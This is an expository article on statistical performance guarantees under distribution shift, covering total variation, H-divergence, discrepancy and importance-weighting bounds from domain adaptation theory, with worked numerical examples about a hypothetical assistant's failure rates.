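# Performance guarantees under a change of distribution, and whether they extend to general-purpose AI

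## What a guarantee under a change of distribution claims

In machine learning, a performance guarantee is a proven upper limit on how often a model fails or how serious its errors are. Textbook guarantees assume that developers test a model on cases from the same probability distribution as the cases it meets in use. In practice the two distributions often differ, which statisticians call distribution shift or dataset shift. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a user's corporate mailbox and may then class ordinary personal e-mails as spam when the user installs it on a home computer.

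Theorists have proved several kinds of theorem for this situation. Some add a distance between the two distributions to the failure rate found in testing. Others reweight the test cases to resemble the cases in use, and still others take the worst case over a set of distributions. Theorists developed most of this theory for models with a single task. It is harder to say how much of it applies to general-purpose AI models, which people use for requests of almost any kind.

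### Loss, risk and the case without a shift

P is the source distribution, from which the training or test data come, and Q is the target distribution, which describes the cases the model is used on. Each case consists of an input x and a correct output, or label, y. A loss function gives every answer a penalty between 0 and 1. Redko and colleagues define the true risk of a model as its expected loss under a distribution, and the empirical risk as its average loss on a finite sample. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the failure rate. R(P) and R(Q) are the true risks of one fixed model under P and Q.

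Suppose an assistant, a model that answers written prompts, fails on 1% of test prompts, so that R(P) = 0.01. The label for a prompt is usually whatever standard a grader uses to pass or fail an answer, rather than one fixed string of words.

When P and Q are equal, the only uncertainty comes from random sampling. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample, the empirical risk and the true risk differ by at most ε. For example, developers who count 100 failures in 10,000 independent prompts can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1.2%.

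A test with no failures also puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is under 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred prompts without a failure put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

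The rule holds only under three conditions. The developers must fix the model before they draw the tests. The draws must be independent, so 300 rewordings of one prompt count as far fewer than 300 tests. Most importantly, the prompts must come from the distribution the claim is about. If they come from P, 3/n is an upper limit on R(P) but not on R(Q), which could have any value.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

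How R(Q) can differ from R(P) depends on what has changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions, where p and q are the probabilities under the two distributions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). The paper's example is the sentiment of posts on two social platforms. A post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the platforms carry different mixtures of posts. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a model that analyses coughs is released as a public phone app and begins to receive recordings from phone microphones.

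Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y) and q(x | y) = p(x | y). Suppose that influenza accounts for 5% of a clinic's patients in June and 30% in January, and produces the same symptoms in both months. A patient with a fever and a cough is more likely to have influenza in January than in June, so q(y | x) changes too, whereas under covariate shift it would stay the same. If the input completely determines the label, a label shift is also a covariate shift.

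Concept shift changes the relation between input and correct output. In its pure form, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so q(x) = p(x), but q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change within a week of an election, even if people ask the question just as often.

Real shifts mix these forms. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found either one alone insufficient for common tasks. As a compromise, *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) allows both at once, multiplying the source probability of each pair (x, y) by one weight that depends on x and another that depends on y. This model reduces to covariate shift when the y-weight is constant and to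 label shift when the x-weight is constant. It still cannot represent a change that reverses the right answer for some inputs and leaves the others unchanged.

### Measures of the distance between P and Q

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. For distributions over a finite list, it equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all items x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

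The density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under P. It is defined everywhere only if overlap holds, meaning that every input possible under Q is also possible under P. If the test set contains no prompts in Swahili and users send some, overlap fails, and no reweighting of the test results can show how well the system performs on those prompts.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over cases from Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio: KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the distributions agree, has no upper limit, and is infinite when overlap fails. It is also asymmetric, so KL(P‖Q) is generally a different number.

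A hypothetical breakdown of the assistant's prompts illustrates all of these. Suppose the mix of prompts within each kind is the same in testing and in use.

| Kind of prompt | Share of tests (P) | Share in use (Q) | Density ratio w | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| Writing | 45% | 40% | 0.89 | 0% |
| Medical | 5% | 10% | 2 | 20% |

The total variation distance is half of (0 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.05. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.022. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) lists inequalities that connect such measures, including one showing that total variation never exceeds the square root of the KL divergence, which here gives a limit of 0.15. Pinsker's inequality, a sharper standard result, halves the divergence before taking the root and gives 0.105. Both limits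 are correct but well above the true 0.05, so converting from one measure to another loses precision.

### The total variation bound

The simplest guarantee under a shift needs only a loss between 0 and 1. Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on a case. The difference between the two risks is a sum over all cases:

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] × ℓ(x, y)

Where a case is less likely under Q than under P, the bracket is negative, and dropping the term can only raise the sum. In the terms that remain the bracket is positive, and replacing the loss by 1, its largest value, can again only raise the sum. What is left is the total extra probability that Q gives to the cases it favours. That is exactly the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, and so:

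R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.05, the assistant's failure rate can rise from 1% to at most 6%. In the invented breakdown, the actual rate under Q is 2%, because medical prompts double from 5% to 10% of the total and the assistant fails on a fifth of them. The limit is much higher than this because the proof doesn't take into account which prompts fail. Without more information the limit can't be lowered, since the rate would be exactly 6% if the extra 5% of traffic were all prompts on which the assistant always fails, replacing prompts on which it never fails.

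The bound adds the distance to R(P), so the limit on R(Q) can't be lower than the distance, however reliable the model is. If the distance is 5%, an assistant that fails on one test prompt in a million still gets a limit slightly above 5%. More testing on P doesn't get around this. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, then with 95% confidence R(P) is below 0.1% and R(Q) is below 5.1%. Past a certain point, improving the guarantee requires knowing more about Q.

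The derivation used the distance between the distributions of input-label pairs, which under covariate shift equals the distance between the distributions of inputs alone. If the labels may change as well, the limit needs a third term. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, derive it for the case where the input fully determines the label, by a rule f under P and a rule g under Q. If the model is judged by g throughout, moving the inputs from P to Q changes its risk by at most the total variation distance between the input distributions. If the inputs stay at P, replacing f with g changes the risk by at most the share of source inputs on which the two rules disagree. R(Q) is therefore at most the sum of R(P), that share, and the distance between the input distributions. If the distance is 0.05 and the right answer has changed for 2% of prompts,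 the assistant's risk is 1% under P and at most 8% under Q.

The same theorem appears with different constants, so a reader comparing published numbers needs to check how each source defines the distance between distributions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a variation divergence equal to twice the total variation distance, which would give the assistant a bound of 11% instead of the 6% derived above.

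### Why samples do not reveal the distance

To use the bound, someone has to estimate TV(P, Q). The obvious method is to collect prompts from testing and from use and compare their frequencies. This fails when the collection of possible prompts is so large that no prompt is common. Two samples of 1,000 prompts from the same collection will probably share none, so the distance between the observed frequencies will be 1 although the true distance is 0. If P and Q instead cover separate halves of the collection, the true distance is 1, but the samples will probably still contain 2,000 different prompts. With n equally likely prompts, repeats start to appear only after about √n draws, and until then nobody can tell the two cases apart from the samples.

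Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, study this problem for two unknown distributions over n items. Estimating both distributions and comparing them takes a number of samples at least proportional to n. Their test instead counts repeats within and between the samples, and the number it needs grows roughly as n^(2/3). A lower bound shows that no method can do much better. Daskalakis and colleagues give the number needed to tell identical distributions from ones at least ε apart as the larger of n^(1/2)/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), leaving constants aside. For a million possible prompts and a distance of 0.05, that is about half a million samples. Language allows far more than a million prompts, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words.

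That is the number of samples needed to detect a difference. A guarantee requires showing that the distance is small, which is harder. Telling a small distance from a larger one takes a number of samples that grows as n/log n, almost in proportion to the number of items, n. For KL divergence, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, in general, no number of samples is enough even to tell identical distributions from distant ones, because an item too rare to appear in any sample can still contribute an enormous logarithm. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) point out in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* that total variation has a similar defect over infinite domains such as the real numbers, since a sample of any fixed size will miss some large differences.

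These are worst-case results about arbitrary distributions, and they weaken when something is known about the distributions' structure. For instance, Daskalakis and colleagues note that if one of the two distributions is uniform, about √n samples are enough for KL divergence. Checking only some events can also underestimate a distance, but not overestimate it. A single well-chosen event can therefore prove that a distance is large. If medical prompts make up 5% of the tests and 10% of the traffic, the total variation distance is at least 0.05. Proving that it is no more than 0.05 would require checking every event, including differences between individual prompts that the three broad categories hide.

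Many of those events have no bearing on performance, which is a second complaint against total variation. Kifer and colleagues imagine two distributions that differ only on real numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. The two are the same for practical purposes, but the distance between them is 0.2 on their doubled scale, or 0.1 on the scale used here. In an extreme case, an assistant's software might stamp the date on every prompt in use, while the test prompts carry no date. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows any failure rate up to 100%, even if the date makes no difference to the answers. Ben-David and colleagues respond to both complaints by considering only the events that a limited class of models can pick out.

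### What every bound must supply

A bound on R(Q) requires a measure of distance, a value for that distance, and an assumption about the labels on the target. The measure determines which changes count and how heavily. The value can be estimated from samples, if the measure permits it, or chosen as the largest shift to guard against. In the second case, the guarantee applies only if the real shift is no larger than the chosen value.

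The assumption about labels is the one that cannot be checked with unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers is wrong on 1% of source cases, and every correct answer is reversed in use. The distribution of inputs is unchanged, so any distance between source and target inputs is 0, but the failure rate is now 99%. Covariate shift excludes this case by assumption, and Feng and Tian's bound covers it only through the disagreement term, which cannot be computed without labels from the target. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as random even when the input is known, which allows for noisy labels and for causes that the input does not record. A guarantee for an assistant needs to allow for this randomness, because two graders may disagree about the same answer, and the graders who set the standard in testing are seldom the people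 who use the model.

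## Bounds based on a divergence between source and target

Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a distance that covers only the events a chosen class of classifiers can pick out. Testers can estimate this distance from unlabelled samples. The bound on the target risk also contains the joint error, λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from Q.

The theorem concerns classifiers with two outputs, 0 and 1, such as a program that marks product reviews as negative or positive. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of classifiers the developers could have ended up with. One common class is the linear classifiers. Each linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. The argument involves several classifiers, so R(P, h) and R(Q, h) stand for the risks of a particular classifier h.

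### The H-divergence and the VC dimension

A classifier splits the possible inputs into those it answers with 1 and those it answers with 0. The H-divergence between P and Q is twice the largest difference that any such split reveals:

div(H) = 2 × max |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|, over all h in H

Suppose one linear classifier in H outputs 1 for 40% of source reviews and 55% of target reviews, and no other classifier in H shows a larger difference. The H-divergence is then 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 2. If H contained a classifier for every event, half the H-divergence would equal the total variation distance. A smaller class gives the same or a lower value.

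The richness of the class also determines how many samples a tester needs. A very rich class will contain some rule that separates two finite samples by chance, even if both come from the same distribution. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Redko and colleagues illustrate it with straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side. Some line produces each of the eight possible labellings of three points in a triangle. No set of four points allows this, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers in general, it is one more than the number of features. The VC dimension doesn't always match the number of adjustable parameters. For example, Redko and colleagues describe a class of sine curves with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

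Let d be the VC dimension of H, and suppose the tester draws m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

div(H) ≤ estimated div(H) + 4√[(d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m]

If d is finite, the square root shrinks towards 0 as m grows. The vast number of possible prompts makes total variation impractical to estimate for language, but it is not an obstacle here because the number of possible inputs does not appear in the square root.

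### Deriving the bound

The target risk of h depends on where h differs from the correct answer. The correct answers under Q are unknown, so the proof compares h with other members of H. Each pair h and h′ in H has a set of inputs on which the two disagree. The symmetric difference class, HΔH, consists of the classifiers that output 1 on exactly such a set.

D(P, h, h′) is the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree, and D(Q, h, h′) is the share of target inputs on which they disagree. By definition, div(HΔH) is twice the largest difference between these shares over all pairs in H. The difference for any pair is therefore at most ½ div(HΔH).

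The proof also needs a reference classifier, g, which is the member of H with the lowest sum of source and target risk. That sum is the joint error, λ = R(P, g) + R(Q, g). The bound then takes three steps:

1. R(Q, h) ≤ R(Q, g) + D(Q, h, g). Wherever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error.
2. D(Q, h, g) ≤ D(P, h, g) + ½ div(HΔH). Moving from target inputs to source inputs changes the disagreement by no more than half the divergence.
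3. D(P, h, g) ≤ R(P, h) + R(P, g). Wherever h and g disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong.

Substituting each line into the one before, and collecting the two risks of g into λ, gives:

R(Q, h) ≤ R(P, h) + ½ div(HΔH) + λ

For example, suppose a review classifier is wrong on 5% of source reviews and half the divergence is 0.1. If some classifier in H is wrong on 1% of source reviews and 2% of target reviews, then λ is at most 0.03, and the review classifier's target error is at most 18%.

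A tester who has only an estimate of the divergence must add a sampling term. The VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H, and the published theorem, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, reads:

R(Q, h) ≤ R(P, h) + ½ estimated div(HΔH) + 4√[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

Halving the divergence should also halve its sampling error, so a factor of 2 before the root would be enough. The published factor of 4 is valid but makes the bound looser than necessary. The inequality holds for every h in H at once, so developers can choose h after looking at the data.

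### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the H-divergence, a tester discards the original labels, marks every source input 0 and every target input 1, and trains a classifier from H to tell them apart. This domain classifier's balanced error is the average of its error rates on source and target inputs, so guessing gives 0.5. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the estimated H-divergence equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest balanced error that any classifier in H achieves on the samples. The proof assumes that for every classifier in H, H also contains the classifier that gives the opposite labels.

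| Balanced error of the domain classifier | Estimated divergence | Amount added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |

When a classifier can perfectly separate source data from target data, the bound is vacuous, but the model may still perform well on the target. For example, a date stamp that appears only in the target data makes the distance as large as possible, even if it is irrelevant to the task, because a linear domain classifier can detect it. Restricting the comparison to H removes irrelevant differences only when no classifier in H can detect them.

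The estimate can also be too low. The theorem requires div(HΔH), but a trained domain classifier gives only a lower bound on it, for two reasons that Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. First, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so training may miss a better one that would give a larger distance. Second, even the best classifier in H gives only div(H), which can be smaller than div(HΔH).

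In an example from *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020), the domain classifier's estimate of the distance is half the true value. The inputs are numbers, and each classifier answers according to the side of a threshold on which a number falls. The source is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and the target evenly between 0 and 1. The best domain classifier with one threshold has a balanced error of 0.275, which gives an estimate of 0.45 to add to the bound. But two classifiers with thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 disagree on the whole source and on only a tenth of the target, so the amount the theorem adds is 0.9. A domain classifier can therefore prove that the distance is large by separating the samples well, but it can't prove that the distance is small.

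### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training uses the same estimate to train a neural network. The network's early layers convert each input into a list of numbers, called features. One branch predicts labels from the features of source examples, and another, the domain classifier, learns to tell source features from target features. At the same time, training adjusts the early layers to make the label branch more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. If the domain classifier ends up doing little better than chance, the estimated divergence between the two sets of features is close to 0.

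In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) describe the HΔH-divergence as the direct motivation for this method. In *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022) regard such methods as effective, especially in computer vision, but warn that aligning the features can match source cases with target cases that have different labels. Classifiers that use the new features may then have a large joint error even though the estimated distance is small.

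### Adding some labelled target examples

Developers sometimes have a few labelled target examples as well as many from the source. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimizes a weighted average of its error on the two samples, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. Let m be the total number of labelled examples and β the share that come from the target. If b is the best classifier in H under Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained classifier h satisfies:

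R(Q, h) ≤ R(Q, b) + 4√[α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)] × √[(2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ))/m] + 2(1 − α)A

Here A is the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling term and λ. The product of square roots is the sampling error in the labelled data, which grows if a few target examples carry most of the weight. The last term is the penalty for using data from the wrong distribution, and it is zero when α = 1. The best α balances the sampling error against this penalty.

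To find that balance, Ben-David and colleagues simplify the bound by dropping its constants and logarithms. Under the simplified bound, it is best to ignore the source data, however much there is, once there are at least d/A² labelled target examples. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, that threshold is about 3,130. With fewer target examples, their formula gives a mixture of source and target data. For 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, the best α is about 0.27, so each target example counts nearly four times as much as a source example. With 2,500 target examples and the same source data, the best α rises to about 0.73.

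The theorem extends to several sources, each with its own weight. One version uses the distance between the target and the weighted mixture of sources, instead of a separate distance for each source. If a shop's new reviews are 60% about books and 40% about DVDs, neither book reviews nor DVD reviews alone match the target, but a mixture in those proportions may match it closely. The joint error in this version is small only if a single classifier does well on both the mixture and the target.

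### The experiment on product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested these ideas on Amazon reviews of apparel, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, always with apparel as the target. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and discarded reviews with three. Each type of product had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. They described each review by its counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, so linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601.

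They trained classifiers with different sources, sample sizes and values of α, and compared the test errors with a simplified version of the bound. Classifiers trained on more distant sources had higher error on apparel reviews. The value of α that minimized the simplified bound also gave a low test error, and in both the bound and the measurements, the best α was higher when there were more target examples. This is modest evidence, from only one target and one kind of task, that the estimated distance can help developers choose between sources and set the weights.

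The numbers were useless as guarantees. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The simplified bound was also lower than the theorem permits. It used the domain classifier's estimate, which is a lower bound on the required distance, and it left out two terms. Ben-David and colleagues omitted λ because they considered it negligible for this task, and the sampling term for the divergence because they considered the unlabelled samples large. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each distribution, the sampling term in the published theorem is about 9.7 at 95% confidence, although the error rate being bounded can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million unlabelled reviews from each distribution. They state that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and present the experiment as an illustration of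 the theory.

### Discrepancy distance

Later work extends the theorem beyond right and wrong answers or makes its distance smaller. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) replaces disagreement with any bounded loss between two predictions. For each pair of models in H, it compares the expected loss between their predictions under P and under Q. The largest difference over all pairs is the discrepancy distance. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. The distance also covers numerical predictions, where the loss might be the absolute difference between two forecasts. The bound's sampling term uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample and often gives a tighter limit than the VC dimension.

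Their bound arranges the remaining terms differently. If a is the best model in H under P, b is the best under Q, and D now stands for the expected loss between two models:

R(Q, h) ≤ R(Q, b) + D(P, h, a) + D(P, a, b) + disc(P, Q)

The proof compares h with b on the target, then moves that comparison to the source, which adds the discrepancy to the bound. It then bounds the distance between h and b on the source by the distance from h to a plus the distance from a to b. Suppose H contains a single classifier, with an error of 10% on both distributions. All the distances are 0, and the new bound gives the correct 10%. The 2010 bound adds the source error of 10% to a joint error of 20% and gives 30%. Neither bound is better in every case. R(Q, b) and D(P, a, b) both depend on target labels.

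Mansour and colleagues also look for weights on the source examples that minimize the discrepancy. Weights cannot help where there are target inputs but no source inputs. If 5% of target reviews are in a language that the source lacks, and two classifiers in H disagree on exactly those reviews, the discrepancy stays at 5% or more.

### Comparing fewer pairs of classifiers

The HΔH-divergence covers all pairs in H, including pairs of classifiers that no developer would use because they do badly on the source. A 2019 paper that Zhang and colleagues build on fixes one member of each pair to be the classifier in use and varies only the other. In the threshold example, if the correct threshold is 0.5 and the classifier uses it, this halves the distance, from 0.9 to 0.45. A margin version applies to classifiers that output scores. It counts a right answer fully only if its score exceeds the next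 best by a set amount.

Zhang and colleagues go further and keep only classifiers whose source error is at most some limit r. With r = 10%, the threshold must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Any two such classifiers disagree on an interval that holds at most 20% of the source and 2% of the target. They never disagree more on the target than on the source, so the localized discrepancy is 0. If the wide distribution is instead the source and the narrow one the target, then with r = 2% the threshold must lie between 0.48 and 0.52. That interval holds 4% of the source and 40% of the target, so the localized discrepancy is 0.36. Source data concentrated near the correct threshold are more informative than data spread evenly, but the HΔH-divergence can't reflect this difference because it is symmetric. In another example, with two clusters of points in each distribution, localization reduces the distance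 from at least 0.68 to less than 0.001.

The improvement depends on λ, because the theorem holds only if r is larger than λ. A tester who sets r too low may exclude the one classifier that works on both distributions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that λ can't be computed and must be assumed small.

PAC-Bayesian bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics, average over classifiers instead of taking the worst pair. They apply to a weighted vote, for which the developers fix one set of weights before seeing the data and choose another afterwards. The KL divergence between the two sets replaces the VC dimension. The bound limits the average risk of a classifier drawn at random according to the final weights. The vote's risk is at most twice that average, because the vote is wrong only where classifiers with at least half the total weight are wrong.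 A 2013 version by Germain and colleagues for shifted distributions uses the average disagreement among pairs drawn according to the weights. Zhang and colleagues object that it contains a term that can't be computed, which has to be small for every choice of weights. A 2016 version listed by Redko and colleagues multiplies by a divergence instead of adding one, but also contains a term that testers can't estimate.

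### Versions based on f-divergences

An f-divergence is the average, under P, of a convex function of the density ratio, where the function is 0 when the ratio is 1. KL divergence and total variation are examples. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) defines a discrepancy for this whole family, restricted to a hypothesis class, with the HΔH-divergence as a special case. The paper claims that the discrepancy never exceeds the corresponding f-divergence. Wang and Mao find an error in the proof, which treats the largest value of a quantity as its largest absolute value. They also point out that the paper's training algorithm omits the absolute value, so its good results in practice don't support the theorem as stated.

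Wang and Mao remove the absolute value and add a scaling factor. Their bound for KL divergence is:

R(Q, h) ≤ R(P, h) + √(2K) + λ

K is a version of KL(Q‖P) that depends only on how h disagrees with other members of H, and it never exceeds the full divergence. For the assistant's prompts in the hypothetical breakdown, the full divergence is 0.022, so the middle term is at most 0.21. Pinsker's inequality gave 0.105 from the same divergence, and needed no λ under covariate shift. The middle term is therefore smaller than 0.105 only if restricting the divergence to H reduces it to less than a quarter of its full value. Wang and Mao report better accuracy than the 2021 method on three standard benchmarks when they use their measure for training. These results support the training method but don't show how close the bound is to the true risk.

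### Why the joint error remains

Redko and colleagues tabulate 24 groups of learning bounds for domain adaptation and mark 16 as containing a term that can't be estimated. Some of the others avoid that term by assuming more, for instance that the target is a mixture of known sources. The term is hard to remove because labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't determine the target labels. In the earlier example of reversed answers, any classifier that is wrong on a share s of the source is wrong on 1 − s of the target. The two errors add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound is rightly vacuous.

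Rearranging the bound moves this difficulty to another term. Wang and Mao show that λ can be replaced by the smaller of two errors, the target error of the correct source rule and the source error of the correct target rule. This replacement is less pessimistic than λ when the relation between inputs and labels changes, but it still depends on the target labels. Dhouib and Maghsudi replace the source risk of h with a quantity that is small when some classifier does well on the source and agrees with h on the target. This quantity requires no target labels and, when h is in H, is never larger than the source risk of h, but their bound still includes a joint error term.

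Assuming that λ is small means assuming that a single classifier in H is nearly always right on both distributions. This requires the correct answers to be largely compatible and H to contain a rule that captures them. Covariate shift guarantees only the first, since a class of very simple classifiers may contain no good rule for either distribution. λ can also stay small when the labels change for some inputs, provided those inputs are rare under P or under Q.

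Knowledge of the task can make the assumption reasonable. Ben-David and colleagues argue that one good classifier probably exists for reviews of all products, because words of praise remain positive whatever the product. Without such an argument, developers might try a richer class, which can lower λ but never raise it. A richer class can also make source and target easier to distinguish, so the divergence rises or stays the same. In the extreme case, P and Q have no inputs in common and H contains every possible rule. If each input has one correct label, some classifier is right everywhere and λ is 0, but the divergence is 2 and the bound is again vacuous.

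λ could be estimated from labelled target data, but as Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough of it to do so accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. The same labels could be used to measure the model's target risk directly, whatever the values of λ and the divergence.

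## Importance weighting and its sample cost

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each test case by the density ratio, w(x), so inputs that are more common in use than in testing count for more. This estimates the target risk directly, with no distance or joint error to add. But if P and Q differ a great deal, a few cases carry nearly all the weight, and a million test cases can give a less precise estimate than fifty cases drawn from the target distribution.

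The standard reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which concerns fitting statistical models. Shimodaira proved that when no model in the chosen family is exactly right, weighting each source example by the density ratio leads, with enough data, to the family's best model for the target. If the family contains the true relation, the weights are unnecessary and make the fit noisier. Testers can use the same weights to estimate the risk of a finished model.

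### The weighting identity

The average of w(x) × ℓ(x, y) over the source is a sum over all cases:

Σ p(x) × p(y | x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x, y)

The factor p(x) cancels and leaves q(x) × p(y | x) × ℓ(x, y). Under covariate shift p(y | x) equals q(y | x), so the sum is the average loss under Q:

R(Q) = average over P of w(x) × ℓ(x, y)

In a test of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them medical, the hypothetical assistant fails 10 medical prompts and no others. Medical prompts are twice as common in use as in the test, so each failure has a weight of 2. The weighted failure rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, which is the true rate under Q. The total variation bound was 6%.

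The cancellation requires overlap, and the last step requires covariate shift. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) credits Shimodaira with the result that these two conditions are enough to estimate the target risk, but calls both assumptions strong.

If overlap doesn't hold, as in the earlier example of prompts in Swahili, the estimate leaves out failures on the missing inputs. If those inputs make up 5% of use, a valid upper bound on R(Q) must be 5 percentage points higher. The true weights also average 0.95 over the source instead of 1.

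### A cap on the density ratio

If no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, replacing w(x) by B in the identity can only raise the average. This gives a bound that multiplies the source risk:

R(Q) ≤ B × R(P)

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to show that a learnable task stays learnable under a shift whose ratio is capped at B. Developers who need a target error of ε can train to a source error of ε/B, and the number of examples they need grows only polynomially with B. The error bound is exact when every failure falls on inputs with a ratio of B.

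Its behaviour for reliable models is very different from that of an additive bound, as the limits on R(Q) show:

| Source failure rate | Limit if B = 10 | Limit if total variation distance = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 15% |
| 1% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.01% |

For a model that fails once in 10,000 source cases, the cap guarantees at most one failure in 1,000, while the additive bound still allows about one in 20. Further testing on P can also keep tightening the guarantee. By the 3/n rule, n source tests without a failure put R(Q) below 3B/n. If B = 10, then 30,000 such tests support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. Most of domain adaptation theory can't support such claims, because its bounds add the distance between P and Q to the source error. Redko and colleagues mark only three of their 24 groups of bounds as multiplicative.

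The two columns of the table describe different kinds of knowledge about the shift. A cap of B on the ratio allows a total variation distance as large as 1 − 1/B, which is 0.9 for a cap of 10. A cap can't be derived from the distance alone, because even at a distance of 0.05 the ratio can be infinite if 5% of the new distribution consists of inputs that never occur in testing.

A cap must hold for every input, which is hard to defend. If a news event makes one question 1,000 times more common, B is at least 1,000, even if that question accounts for only 0.1% of traffic. Testers can instead treat such inputs separately and assume that the model fails on all of them:

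R(Q) ≤ B × R(P) + share of target inputs with a ratio above B

With B = 10, a source failure rate of one in 10,000 and 0.1% of traffic above the cap, the limit is 0.2%. This version also covers failures of overlap, where the ratio is infinite. But no amount of source testing can bring the limit below the share of traffic above the cap.

### The second moment of the weights

B is the size of the largest weight, and it may say little about the rest. The accuracy of a weighted estimate depends more on the second moment, M, which is the average of w(x)² over the source. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate M to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give large density ratios more influence as a parameter called the order increases. KL divergence has order 1, and at infinite order only the largest ratio counts. M is the exponential of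 the divergence of order 2:

M = Σ q(x)²/p(x)

M is 1 when P and Q are equal, and it never exceeds B. The variance of the weights is M − 1.

For one fixed model and n source tests, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(Q) ≤ weighted failure rate in the tests + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √[2M ln(1/δ)/n]

For the assistant's three kinds of prompt, B is 2 and M is about 1.06. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the term with B adds 0.04 percentage points and the term with M adds 2.5. If the weighted failure rate in the tests is 2%, the limit is therefore about 4.6%.

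This form of the bound is loose when failures are rare. With no failures in the 10,000 tests, it still gives a limit of 2.6%, whereas 3B/n gives 0.06%. Much of the difference arises because the simplified root uses M, which treats every case as if it could be a failure. A longer form of the theorem has a power of R(Q) under the root, so the sampling term shrinks as failures become rarer.

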